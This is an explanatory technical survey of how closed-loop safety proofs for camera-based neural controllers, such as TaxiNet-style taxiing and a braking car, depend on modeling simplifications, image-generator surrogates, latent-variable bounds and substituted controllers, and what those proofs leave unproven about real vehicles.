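# Modeling shortcuts in closed-loop safety proofs for camera-based controllers, and what they leave unproven

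## What a closed-loop safety proof states, and three kinds of simplification

A camera-based controller is software, usually a neural network, that turns camera images into steering or braking commands. Engineers mostly judge such a controller by driving it, on a track or in a simulator, and counting failures. A closed-loop safety proof is instead a mathematical argument, carried out mostly by computer, that a vehicle under this controller never enters a dangerous state from any of the infinitely many starting states in some range. The closed loop is the repeating cycle in which the camera takes an image, the controller issues a command, and the vehicle moves before the next image. A proof has to cover the whole cycle because errors feed back through it. On a runway, for example, a slightly wrong steering command shifts the vehicle, so the next image shows the runway from a slightly worse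 angle, and a network that makes only small errors on each image can still steer the vehicle off the runway.

A closed-loop safety proof is about a mathematical model of the vehicle, the camera and the scene, which researchers simplify enough for the computation to finish. How far the proof applies to the real vehicle depends on which simplifications they chose and, less obviously, on how they worded the theorem.

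### One turn of the loop

The state, written x, is the list of numbers by which the model describes the vehicle at one moment, such as distance and speed. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as a single equation. In slightly different letters it is:

x′ = f(x, C(P(x, e)))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. P is the camera, which produces an image from the state x and the surroundings e (weather, light, other objects in view). C is the controller, which turns the image into a command. It often has two parts, a network that estimates the vehicle's position from the image and a short control law that computes a command from the estimate. The outermost function, f, is the dynamics model, the equations that give the next state x′ from the present state and the command. For example,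 a car 40 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s is 39 m away 0.05 s later, and how much it has slowed depends on the command that C computed from the camera image.

People know these three functions to very different degrees. C is a file of network weights, so they know it exactly. The dynamics model approximates physics that engineers understand fairly well. P has no formula. As Cai and colleagues point out, nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car 5 m ahead. The published camera-in-the-loop proofs for the two examples below replace P with a camera surrogate, a trained network that turns a state into an image.

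### Two running examples

The first example is an aircraft taxiing down a runway. Boeing developed an experimental system called TaxiNet for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written control law steers along the centerline (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a much smaller network for the same task. Its input is an 8 × 16 grayscale image, taken once a second from a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. They defined failure as straying more than 10 m from the centerline.

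*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) then gave a closed-loop proof for that controller. The state in the proof has two variables, the crosstrack position p (meters left or right of the centerline) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway). The proof shows that the aircraft stays between the runway edges, which are at p = ±10 m. Boeing's own requirement was much stricter. It was to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline, so an aircraft 9 m off the centerline would violate it while still being on the runway. Katz and colleagues also prove that the aircraft converges toward the center.

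In the second example, a car has to stop behind a stationary car. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, proved an early version safe, but their controller received the exact distance and speed. Their system diagram includes a perception component that their theorem leaves out. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, added a camera, using the driving simulator CARLA. One network estimates the distance from an image 20 times a second, and a second network turns that estimate and the car's speed into a braking force, aiming to stop 1 to 3 m short of the stationary car. They built this system to test a detector of unfamiliar images and offered no safety proof. Cai and colleagues supplied the closed-loop analysis in 2024. The state is the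 distance d to the stationary car and the speed v, and the car is safe if it comes to rest before d reaches zero. Only the distance is estimated from camera images; the controller receives the speed directly, and the model treats it as exact.

Both examples are still in use. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train new camera surrogates for both and run a new proof procedure on the braking car. *Closing the Loop* (2026), by the same three authors, tests another tool on the braking car. The taxiing network is a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, but that benchmark has no loop and only checks whether the output of a single pass through the network stays within a margin of a simpler, piecewise linear approximation. None of this work uses a physical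 aircraft or car, and X-Plane and CARLA render even the images that count as real.

### The theorem, with its quantifiers

Vehicles also get pushed around by things that no command controls, such as gusts and bumps. Adding a disturbance w to each step gives xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, C(P(xₖ, eₖ))) + wₖ, where k counts the steps. The theorem then needs five ingredients: an initial set I of starting states, a set E of surroundings, a set W of disturbances, a set U of unsafe states, and a horizon K, the number of steps that the proof covers. In full:

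The state xₖ lies outside U at every step k from 0 to K, for every starting state x₀ in I, every sequence of surroundings e₀, e₁, … in E, and every sequence of disturbances w₀, w₁, … in W.

Testing cannot establish the repeated "every", because good runs don't rule out a bad one that nobody tried. Julian and colleagues ran their taxiing controller 400 times under four kinds of cloud, and after 20 seconds no run was more than 1.015 m off center. They then searched for harmful sequences of small image disturbances and found some that took the aircraft more than 10 m off center.

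But each "every" covers only the values in its set. Akinwande and colleagues write out the sets for both examples in full, which few papers do. For taxiing, I contains all positions within 10 m of the center and all headings within 10° of straight, U is everything beyond 10 m, and the horizon is 320 steps of 0.05 s, or 16 seconds. For braking, the distance runs from 0 to 60 m and the speed from 0 to 30 m/s, and the horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. In both examples, W contains only zero, so "for every disturbance" covers only the case with no disturbance.

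The proof treats the surroundings similarly. When a camera surrogate G replaces the camera, latent variables z replace the surroundings e. These are extra inputs that let G produce different images of the same state. "For every e in E" becomes "for every z in some box of numbers", so the proof covers every image G can produce from that box. No step of the proof addresses whether those images include every image a camera can take.

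The braking theorem cannot hold for every state in the initial set, because a car that starts 1 m from an obstacle at 30 m/s will hit it under any controller. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the initial set into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and try to prove the theorem separately for each of the 10,000 cells.

### Reachable sets and over-approximation

A program checks infinitely many runs at once by computing with sets of states. The reachable set is the set of all states the modeled system can reach from the initial set. The theorem is true exactly when no state reachable within K steps is in U. Finding the reachable set exactly usually takes too much computation, so programs compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others.

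On a grid with distance on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, the car's initial state lies somewhere in one shaded square. After one step of the loop, the possible states from that square fill a thin, curved region. Because this shape is awkward to store, the program draws a rectangle around it and shades every square the rectangle touches. The next step starts from all the shaded squares, including the parts outside the curved region. In an illustration by Cai and colleagues, two steps of this procedure shade nine squares, while the true reachable set would fit into less than the area of three.

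If the shaded region contains no unsafe states, neither does the true reachable set inside it, and the proof succeeds. If the region does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them. Katz and colleagues color safe cells gray and inconclusive cells red, so a red cell isn't necessarily dangerous.

The least dangerous cell of the braking grid, where the car is nearly 60 m away and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s, shows most clearly how bad the padding can get. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read off the released model, such a car stops within three steps, even at zero braking, after rolling less than 3 cm. The simplest method of Cai and colleagues, which returns to whole cells after every step, could not prove this cell safe. The car moves at most 1.5 cm in one step, which is just enough to touch the neighboring cell, so the program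 counts all of that cell as reachable, including its near edge 60 cm closer and its full speed of 0.3 m/s. The same thing happens at each later step, and after about a hundred steps the reachable region extends to the obstacle. With this method they could prove no cell safe. Following the loop for two steps before returning to the grid gave 384 safe cells, and three steps gave 2,669. Simulation had found collisions from 3,463 cells, so 3,868 were still undecided with the three-step method.

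Akinwande and colleagues have since settled all 3,868 open cells, using sharper methods and 1,043 GPU-hours. All but one were safe, which brings the totals to 6,536 safe cells and 3,464 with a collision. All 2,669 cells that the cruder method had proved safe are still counted as safe. Over-approximation had therefore made thousands of proofs fail, but it had not led to a proof that an unsafe cell was safe.

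Tran and colleagues observed the same effect in 2019. Two older methods produced sets too large to be useful after only two steps, because they computed the ranges of speeds and brake commands separately, without keeping track of which command went with which speed. A method that preserved this pairing kept the sets tight for 50 steps.

When the over-approximated set stops changing from one step to the next, it is an invariant set, which the modeled system never leaves once inside, and the proof then extends to unlimited time. Katz and colleagues reach this point 16 seconds into the taxiing run. Over-approximation cannot make the proof wrong mathematically, but computers round numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues state that they do not claim soundness against rounding errors inside the library that computes their bounds. Rounding is a real concern, but it seems small next to the ones that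 follow.

### Restriction, idealization, conservative simplification

The simplifications made in building the model are separate from over-approximation, which happens after the model is in place. They come in three kinds, each with a different effect on the theorem.

A run is a possible history of the vehicle, described as a sequence of states. The real vehicle can produce certain runs under the theorem's conditions, and the model can also produce certain runs.

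A conservative simplification produces a model that allows everything the real system can do under those conditions, and perhaps more. A proof that every run of the model is safe therefore also applies to the real system under those conditions.

A restriction narrows the conditions the theorem covers, for example to fewer starting states, a smaller range of weather, or a shorter time. The theorem stays true, and the model is as faithful as before in the cases that remain.

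An idealization replaces the system with one that behaves differently, so the model omits at least one real run that meets every condition the theorem names. The proof does not cover that run, which may be harmless or may end in a collision.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s sees an obstacle 30 m ahead and brakes as hard as it can. At a constant deceleration a, its stopping distance from speed v is v²/2a. Suppose also that the maximum deceleration on real roads ranges from 5 m/s² in the wet to 8 m/s² in the dry.

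Modeling the brakes as delivering exactly 8 m/s² is an idealization. In this model, a car traveling at 20 m/s stops after 25 m, so the theorem "a car that starts 30 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s stops in time" has a correct proof. On a wet road, the real car needs 40 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, even though it satisfies every condition in the theorem.

Now keep the model and the arithmetic, and add four words to the theorem: "on a dry road". The wet road is no longer a counterexample, merely a case about which the theorem is silent. The same simplification has become a restriction, and nothing changed except the wording. (It works in reverse as well. Someone who quotes the theorem in a brochure and drops the four words has turned it back into an idealization.)

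The conservative version allows any deceleration between 4 and 9 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance in the model is then 50 m, so the proof for 30 m fails. A proof for 50 m succeeds, and it holds on every road in question, wet or dry. This bound is 10 m longer than necessary, since the real car never needs more than 40 m.

Most published models mix these kinds of simplification. In the braking example, the latent variables may take new values at every step, twenty times a second. Real lighting does not flicker like that, so the model includes more variation than the surrogate needs, which is conservative. But the images come from a surrogate whose pictures differ from the camera's. That is an idealization, and the conservative treatment of lighting does not make up for it. The distinction is easier to see with three sets: the runs of the real vehicle, the runs of the model, and the region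 that the program shades. The algorithm guarantees that the shaded region contains every run of the model, but not that the model's runs include every run of the real vehicle.

Better algorithms therefore help with only one of the two links. Tran and colleagues could compute the reachable sets of their model exactly, but the model had no camera. The following year, Cai and Koutsoukos tested a version with a camera in simulated rain heavier than any in the training data. The car's distance estimate was wrong, and it hit the stopped vehicle. The two studies used separately trained controllers, so the crash does not refute the earlier theorem, but a model without a camera cannot represent this kind of run. Cai and colleagues write that, in their own case too, safety with the image generator in the loop does not guarantee safety in the real world.

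### Abstract and operational guarantees

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, have put the step from model to vehicle into a general scheme. An abstract guarantee is a property that someone has proved of a model, together with whatever went into building it, such as training data or pre-trained networks. An operational guarantee is the same kind of property asserted of the real vehicle in its real surroundings, and it has to be falsifiable: something could happen on the road that would show it to be untrue. Assumptions connect the two:

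abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee

An assumption in this scheme is a statement about the model and the world together. An example is "no distribution shift", meaning that the images and measurements in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data used in design. The scheme requires that an assumption could turn out to be either true or false, which rules out vague statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

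The three kinds of simplification require different assumptions. A restriction assumes that today's case is one of the covered ones, for instance that the road is dry and the speed is below 20 m/s. A driver or a sensor can often check that. Together, the covered conditions form the operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, light and speed in which a system is meant to work. A conservative simplification assumes that the real behavior lies somewhere within the model's allowance, for instance that the brakes deliver between 4 and 9 m/s². Checking this takes measurement, but the assumption has a fair chance of being true.

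Taken literally, an idealization assumes that the vehicle behaves exactly as the model does, for example that the brakes deliver 8 m/s² and the camera records exactly what the surrogate draws. This is nearly always false, and the scheme then gives no operational guarantee, although the vehicle may still be safe. Li and colleagues a little loosely call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, but in their formula it is only sufficient, in combination with the proof. To get a guarantee from an idealized model, somebody has to make the simplification conservative by replacing "the same as" with "within a specified distance of" and proving the theorem again with that distance allowed for.

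Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (checking a system while it operates). The team marked every passage that stated a guarantee or a condition for one, and found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They sorted the assumptions under 14 tags, which they developed from the material as they went, and grouped the tags into four categories. One assumption may carry several tags, so the shares are out of the 637 tags assigned in total.

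| What the assumption concerns | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modeling (how the system is abstracted, whether the model is valid, properties of neural networks) | 53.8% |
| External constraints (environment, people, faults, outside tools) | 19.0% |
| Physical (dynamics, actuators, timing, starting states) | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The initial set, which belongs to the physical category, accounts for 6.0% of the tags, or about 38 across 104 papers. Sensing and perception account for about 54.

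Li and colleagues name four gaps. First, many safety and robustness guarantees hold only from particular starting states, though a reader might take them to be general. Second, papers rarely state their conditions on sensing and perception, even where the guarantee depends on them. Perception also makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees, the reverse of what one would expect. Third, papers seldom state what they assume about their neural networks. Fourth, they tend to express uncertainty as fixed bounds without probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how much risk remains. The proposed remedies mostly concern reporting. Li and colleagues want papers to give the size and shape of the initial set, state limits on sensor noise, dropouts and delay, and show how the result changes as each of these is loosened.

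These percentages are uncertain, and 8.5% is weak evidence of how much attention researchers pay to perception. The corpus covers cyber-physical systems in general, and a paper about a machine without a camera has little reason to discuss perception. The sorting was manual, with only a 10–20% sample coded twice. The study acknowledges that the broad tag for system abstraction (35.5% of the total) may include assumptions that belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks, and that page limits may explain why some assumptions went unstated. The 8.5% figure is better evidence of how often papers state their perception assumptions. Leaving them out is a serious problem for a camera-based controller, because an unstated restriction works like an idealization. The problem is likely to be worst for P, the only function in the loop for which nobody has a formula.

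## Replacing the camera with an image generator

A single state of the taxiing aircraft corresponds to infinitely many camera images. An aircraft 2 m left of the centerline and pointing straight ahead may be beside a painted dash or between two dashes. The runway may have skid marks, and the sun may be low or behind cloud. The two state variables determine where the runway's edges appear in the image, but the rest depends on surroundings that nobody can list. Katz and colleagues point out that writing down the set of real images would require defining, in pixel values, what it is to look like a runway.

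When the images are simulated, the camera is a program. X-Plane computes every pixel from the aircraft's position and its own settings. In principle that program could serve as P in the proof, but it is far too large and irregular for the tools that compute reachable sets. Researchers have had some success with simpler renderers. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) shows how to compute upper and lower bounds for every pixel over a whole range of camera positions, in scenes made of Gaussian splats (soft colored blobs that software fits to photographs of a place). The method in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) builds each picture out of separate objects, bounds the pixels as the objects move, and carries the bounds around the closed loop, so far for toy problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Such bounds are sound for the renderer, but the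 rendered scene may still differ from the real one, for example if a puddle formed after the place was photographed.

Before 2021, people who verified image networks mostly took one real image and let every pixel change by a small amount. The resulting set of images is easy to define, but it includes many images with speckle and none with skid marks.

### From 128 pixels to four numbers

Even with a perfect definition of a runway image, a proof over pixel values would have had too many cells to check. The taxiing controller's input has 128 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3 × 10³⁸. Splitting position and heading into 128 parts each gives 16,384 cells.

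Katz and colleagues made the smaller grid usable with a camera surrogate G. Its output has the same format as the controller's input, so they could join the two networks end to end:

h(x, z) = C(G(x, z))

For taxiing, h has four inputs: the position p, the heading error θ and two latent variables. The image still exists inside the joined network, as 128 intermediate values, but nobody has to describe it. Each grid cell covers 17 cm of position and just under half a degree of heading error. For each cell, a program looks for the smallest and largest steering commands that h can produce from any state in the cell and any permitted values of the latent variables. These states and values form a four-dimensional box, which the program keeps splitting into smaller boxes until it has bounded both commands to within 0.0001. The dynamics model then gives the cells that the aircraft can reach in one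 step, just as it would for a controller that received its position directly.

The braking example works the same way. The surrogate of Cai and colleagues takes five inputs, the distance and four latent variables. The speed bypasses the camera and is the sixth input to the joined network. Without the surrogate, the network would have 1,025 inputs for gray images, one for each of the 32 × 32 pixels and one for the speed.

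### A copy of a generator

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 X-Plane images, at random positions up to 11 m either side of the centerline and headings up to 30° off. Each began as a color picture of 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. They cropped it, converted it to grayscale, shrank it to 8 × 16 pixels and shifted the brightness so that the pixels averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture that is darker by the same amount everywhere therefore gives the same input. Julian and colleagues had trained this controller on such images, so for this controller the cropping and shrinking are part of C rather than an idealization, and a real aircraft using it would perform them too.

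The surrogate began as a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a discriminator network to tell generated images from real ones, and a generator network to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. During training, each of the two latent variables takes random values between −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues meant these variables to account mainly for the aircraft's position along the runway, which is not part of the state but determines whether a dash is in view.

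This generator had 2.76 million parameters and a convolutional design that most verification tools of the time could not handle, so the team trained a plain network of 232,000 parameters to replace it. When they trained the small network against the existing discriminator, it produced only the gaps between the dashes, a common GAN failure called mode collapse. Training it to imitate the large generator's images for random states and latent values worked much better, and the team used that copy in the proof.

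The theorem therefore applies to a copy of an image generator trained on downsampled images from a runway simulation. From nine starting positions, the controller steered the simulated aircraft along similar paths whether its images came from X-Plane or from the generator, which is some evidence that these substitutions introduced little error. But this comparison tested only nine starting positions, and the proof was meant to establish safety beyond the cases tested.

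### The distance to the nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues were open about this weak point and proposed a way to measure it. For each training image o, taken at state x, they compute the distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce at that state:

r(o) = min over z of ‖o − G(x, z)‖

The bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel differences. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does changing all 128 pixels by 0.088 each. The generator's recall is the share of training images for which r is below a chosen limit. The measure worked for ranking generators, with clearly smaller distances for the good copy than for the collapsed one. The good copy's worst match was an image in which the runway's edge line lay at a slightly wrong angle.

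Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, had already defined a set of changed images by letting a latent vector range over a bounded region. They used it to train neural networks to withstand corrupted images and changes of lighting. They required every real changed image to have a close neighbor in the set, which is the worst-case property a safety proof needs. Separately, they required real images to be likely under random draws, which matters for average performance. They point out that both properties can be computed on images held back from training. Katz and colleagues instead computed recall on the images used to train the generator, assuming that these represent the rest.

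A small distance between a real image and its nearest generated neighbor also doesn't show that the controller will respond to them similarly. Julian and colleagues had already found small image disturbances that steer this same aircraft off the runway. If the position estimate changed by at most L meters per unit of image distance, the estimates for two images a distance r apart would differ by at most L × r meters. Katz and colleagues report distances but no L. Akinwande and colleagues later measured the copy's typical error as 0.0407 per pixel with both latent variables at zero, which is a distance of about 0.46 over 128 pixels. If L were 4 m, a value chosen only for illustration, the estimated position could be off by 1.8 m, more than the 1.5 m that Boeing's requirement allowed the aircraft to stray from the centerline.

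Recall also measures coverage of single images, but a run contains many. Suppose that 1% of real images have no near neighbor among the generated ones. An aircraft taking one image a second captures 16 during a 16-second taxi. If the images were independent, the chance that at least one had no near neighbor would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The proof does not cover a run that contains such an image, though the image may well be harmless.

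The theorem uses none of these distances and covers only the images that G can produce, not others close to them. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing assumption that, for every state and every condition of the surroundings, some generated image lies within a distance ε of the real one. It then requires safety under every image within ε of a generated one. If the computed set contains the real state at one step, the real image is among those allowed for, so the computed set at the next step contains the next real state. If the assumption is true, the surrogate is therefore a conservative simplification rather than an idealization.

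Ma and colleagues' evidence for the assumption is weaker than the theorem requires. For each test image, they search for the z that reproduces it best. They report the average squared error, which falls quickly as the number of latent variables rises from 2 to 64. The search may miss the best z, so the individual errors are, if anything, too high. But an average cannot establish a claim about every image. If 99 images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.1, the average is only about 0.002.

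### How the latent bounds decide what is proved

A wider range for the latent variables makes the theorem stronger but harder to prove. If the range is a single point, the generator produces only one image per state. The mathematics doesn't determine how wide the range should be, so researchers choose the width, and their published choices differ greatly.

Katz and colleagues first allowed both latent variables their full training range of −1 to 1. They cut it to −0.8 to 0.8 after noticing in their initial verification results that the generator often produced images with artifacts near the edges of the range. Each variable keeps 1.6/2 = 80% of its range, so the latent square keeps 0.8² = 64% of its area. (Katz and colleagues do not give this percentage; it follows from the two ranges.) Training draws the latent variables uniformly from the full range, so the proof does not cover 36% of random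 draws.

The cut is reasonable because a camera would not record an artifact, and recall hardly changed. But the team made the cut after seeing verification results, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether images were removed because they were unrealistic or because they hurt those results. Fixing the range beforehand, on held-out images, would avoid this doubt.

The cut in the braking example is of another order. Cai and colleagues specify four latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the proof, each may range only from −0.01 to 0.01. The peak of the bell curve has height 0.399, so one variable falls within that strip with probability

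2 × 0.01 × 0.399 ≈ 0.008

and all four do so with probability 0.008⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹, or about 4 in a billion. This figure too is absent from the paper and follows from its settings. In terms of distance, a random draw lies on average 1.9 from the origin, while the farthest corner of the verified box lies 0.02 from it.

The proof covers 4 billionths of the latent values, but this figure does not measure the share of possible camera images it covers. A generator's images can be almost independent of its latent variables, in which case the tiny box yields nearly every image the generator can produce. The images can also change strongly near zero and weakly farther out. If instead every pixel changed in proportion to z, the box would contain half a percent of the variation between −2 and 2, the range that contains about 95% of the draws of each variable. Cai and colleagues do not report how their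 generator's images vary with z, so we cannot tell which case applies. They do say that wider latent ranges will require more scalable methods, which suggests that ±0.01 was the limit of what they could compute.

The complete result for the gray braking grid uses the same box. Akinwande and colleagues settled the last open cells with the generator released by Cai and colleagues, keeping its latent variables within 0.01 of zero. For the 6,536 safe cells, "every image" means every image the generator produces from that box, and it may produce little more than one per distance.

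Narrowing the box does not produce a useful restriction, because a condition such as "z is within 0.01 of zero" refers to nothing outside the network, so nobody can check whether it holds on a given day.

### No latent variables, or physical ones

Two groups have recently offered ways out of this difficulty, and they point in opposite directions.

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) remove the latent variables, so their surrogate produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that GAN latents exist to make images varied, whereas verification requires accurate images, and that nobody can justify a range for a variable with no physical meaning. Each latent variable also widens the set of images at every step, which enlarges the reachable set.

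The other distinctive choice concerns training. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, has two parts:

loss = image error + λ × (C(real image) − C(generated image))²

The image error gives extra weight to the parts of the picture that matter for control. In the 2025 version these were the dark pixels; white runway markings would need the opposite rule. The second term penalizes the surrogate when the controller responds differently to the generated image than to the real one, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty does not hide the controller's mistakes, at least on the training images, because a surrogate whose images produce the same commands from C as the real ones also reproduces C's wrong commands.

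Geng and colleagues compare their surrogate with a GAN on four problems. Its mean squared image error is 3.2 to 16.6 times lower, the error in the resulting command 1.6 to 16.9 times lower, and the gap between surrogate and original trajectories 1.2 to 50 times lower. Under the same verifier, the reachable sets over time come out 2 to 637 times smaller. Results in the 2025 version separate the two design choices. There the team measured how far surrogate trajectories strayed from the originals, as a bound meant to hold for 95% of runs:

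| Surrogate | Pole on a cart | Car on a hill | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with latent variables | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| No latent variables, image error only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| No latent variables, plus controller term | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

Most of the improvement comes before the controller term, which takes off a further 9 to 24%.

These gains are real, but the test problems favor the method. Three of the four are simple animations from Gym, a standard collection of control exercises, with no variation in weather or light. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, so P(x, e) becomes P(x) before they introduce the surrogate. Where the surroundings do not vary, latent variables can only add error, and dropping them is right. On a real road, one image per state is an idealization unless the theorem states the single set of conditions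 it assumes. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting. They also state that their guarantees hold only for the surrogate loop, and that they judge its fidelity by measurement alone.

Akinwande and colleagues, writing in September 2026, agree that a box of GAN noise corresponds to no clear range of conditions, but object that a surrogate with a single image per state leaves out the variation that makes the camera hard to verify. They propose a surrogate called a stochastic world model, in which a latent variable can represent a physical quantity. Their model for color braking images has one such variable, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. The theorem then holds for every sun altitude in that range, and anybody with a clock and an almanac can check whether this condition is met. Geng and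 colleagues' argument against meaningless latent variables does not apply to this design, although each variable still adds computation to the proof.

The state alone determines the layout of features in the image. The latent variable enters only near the end of the network, where it rescales and shifts whole layers of the image, so a change in lighting cannot alter the car's apparent position. A lower sun lengthens shadows, but the generator can imitate this only by blending patterns the state has already determined. During training the sun stays fixed for a whole run, while the proof allows it to change abruptly at every step. No latent variable represents fog, rain or other vehicles.

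The team fits this surrogate only to images, not to the controller's responses. As a result, the same surrogate can be used with several controllers, and comparing the controller's behavior on real and generated images remains an independent check. The controller still influences the surrogate indirectly, because the training images come from runs that it drove, which affected which states appear and how often.

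Akinwande and colleagues report fidelity on frames they held out of their own training. The root mean square error is the typical error per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity measures how closely shapes and contrasts agree, and equals 1 for identical images.

| Images | Surrogate | Parameters | Root mean square error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Large GAN generator | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
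| Taxiing | Small copy used in the proof | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, gray | GAN generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, gray | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, color | GAN generator | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, color | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

For taxiing, the comparison if anything favors the small copy, since the generator it imitates was trained on the test frames. The braking comparison is harder to interpret because the color world model receives the true sun altitude of each frame, whereas each GAN has to match every frame with its latent variables at zero. The choice of latent values can change the error a lot. In Wong and Kolter's lighting experiments, the error was 0.006 with the best latent value and averaged 0.049 over random ones. Cai and colleagues also have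 not published their training images. These may include some of the test frames, which would help the GANs, or show a different road, which would hurt them. The world models' advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

An error of 0.118 per pixel is also large. Over the 3,072 color values of a 32 × 32 image, it adds up to the same squared distance as switching about 43 of them from darkest to brightest. If the picture spans 45°, a car 1.8 m wide and 40 m away is less than two pixels across and touches at most nine pixels, or 27 color values. Protecting the braking proof with the method of Ma and colleagues, using an ε as large as this typical error, would therefore require allowing for images from which the car has vanished, and no controller could pass. The surrogate's actual errors are surely spread over road and sky rather than concentrated on the car, but a limit on pixel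 distance cannot specify where errors fall. A limit on the error in estimated distance would be more relevant.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge most of the remaining limits. They trained and tested on simulated frames, and no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. Their complete braking result uses Cai and colleagues' GAN, while verification with the color world model has so far settled a little over 80% of its grid. No figures directly compare the two new designs. One of Geng and colleagues' four problems is a braking car, but it uses a different controller, different dynamics and 96 × 96 gray images.

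### A smaller controller than the one released

Researchers have simplified the controller in the joined network as well as the camera, sometimes by choosing a small controller as their example. The taxiing proof concerns the small network of Julian and colleagues, which takes 128 pixels as input, and gives no guarantee for Boeing's TaxiNet. The braking controllers take images of 32 × 32 pixels. The proof covers the vehicle's own software if that software shrinks its images in the same way, but not if the vehicle uses a controller that works on the full image.

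The color braking result contains a more direct substitution. The released controller estimates distance with an attention network, a design in which every part of the image can influence how the network processes every other part. Verification tools bound attention poorly. Akinwande and colleagues therefore put a convolutional network in its place, which combines only neighboring pixels at each layer, and their 4,677 safe cells for color images are about that network. To show what the exchange saves, they trained three estimators on the same simulated frames and gave each 10 GPU-hours:

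| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Mean error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The small attention network yields roughly half as many proofs as a convolutional network of equal size and nearly equal accuracy. The full-sized attention network is more than twice as accurate as the others, but it yields only a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional one. An engineer who installed the most accurate network would therefore have to give up most of the proofs.

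Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 of 10,000 cells safe for the released attention controller, but only after halving the control rate from 20 images a second to 10. At the original rate, the joined network built from their color GAN does not fit in the memory of the processor that Akinwande and colleagues used.

A proof that the cruder network is safe does not show that the more accurate one is safe, because the errors in the table are averages, and a network with a smaller average error can have a larger worst-case error. To extend the proof, someone would have to bound the difference between the two networks' distance estimates over every image the surrogate can produce, then prove the braking theorem again, allowing for that difference.

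## Describing the vehicle with two or three variables

After the controller issues a command, the dynamics model computes where the vehicle goes next. For the taxiing aircraft it consists of two updates:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

The taxi speed v is 5 m/s, the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m, Δt is the length of a step, and φ is the steering angle. The first update moves the aircraft sideways when its nose isn't pointing straight ahead, and the second turns the nose. Katz and colleagues compute the steering angle as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in meters and the angles in degrees, using the network's estimates of p and θ instead of the true values. An aircraft that is 10 m off center and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 7.4° back toward the centerline.

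The model of the braking car is simpler still:

d ← d − v Δt

v ← v − (a₀ + a₁u) Δt

The brake command u lies between 0 and 1. Akinwande and colleagues read the two constants off the released model: a₀ = 2.53 m/s² and a₁ = 5.40 m/s². Cai and colleagues print 0.0042 and 0.009 instead. The two pairs agree if the printed numbers are the speed lost per step as a fraction of 30 m/s, the top speed in the grid. (Taken literally as m/s², they would describe a car that needs 25 minutes to stop from 20 m/s.)

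Both models omit tire slip, wind, sloped ground, and any pitch (tipping forward or back) or roll (leaning sideways) of the vehicle's body. The aircraft model also keeps speed constant. Steering and brakes respond instantly, a simplification covered in the later section on delays. Because both benchmarks set the disturbance to zero, the theorem does not account for these effects elsewhere.

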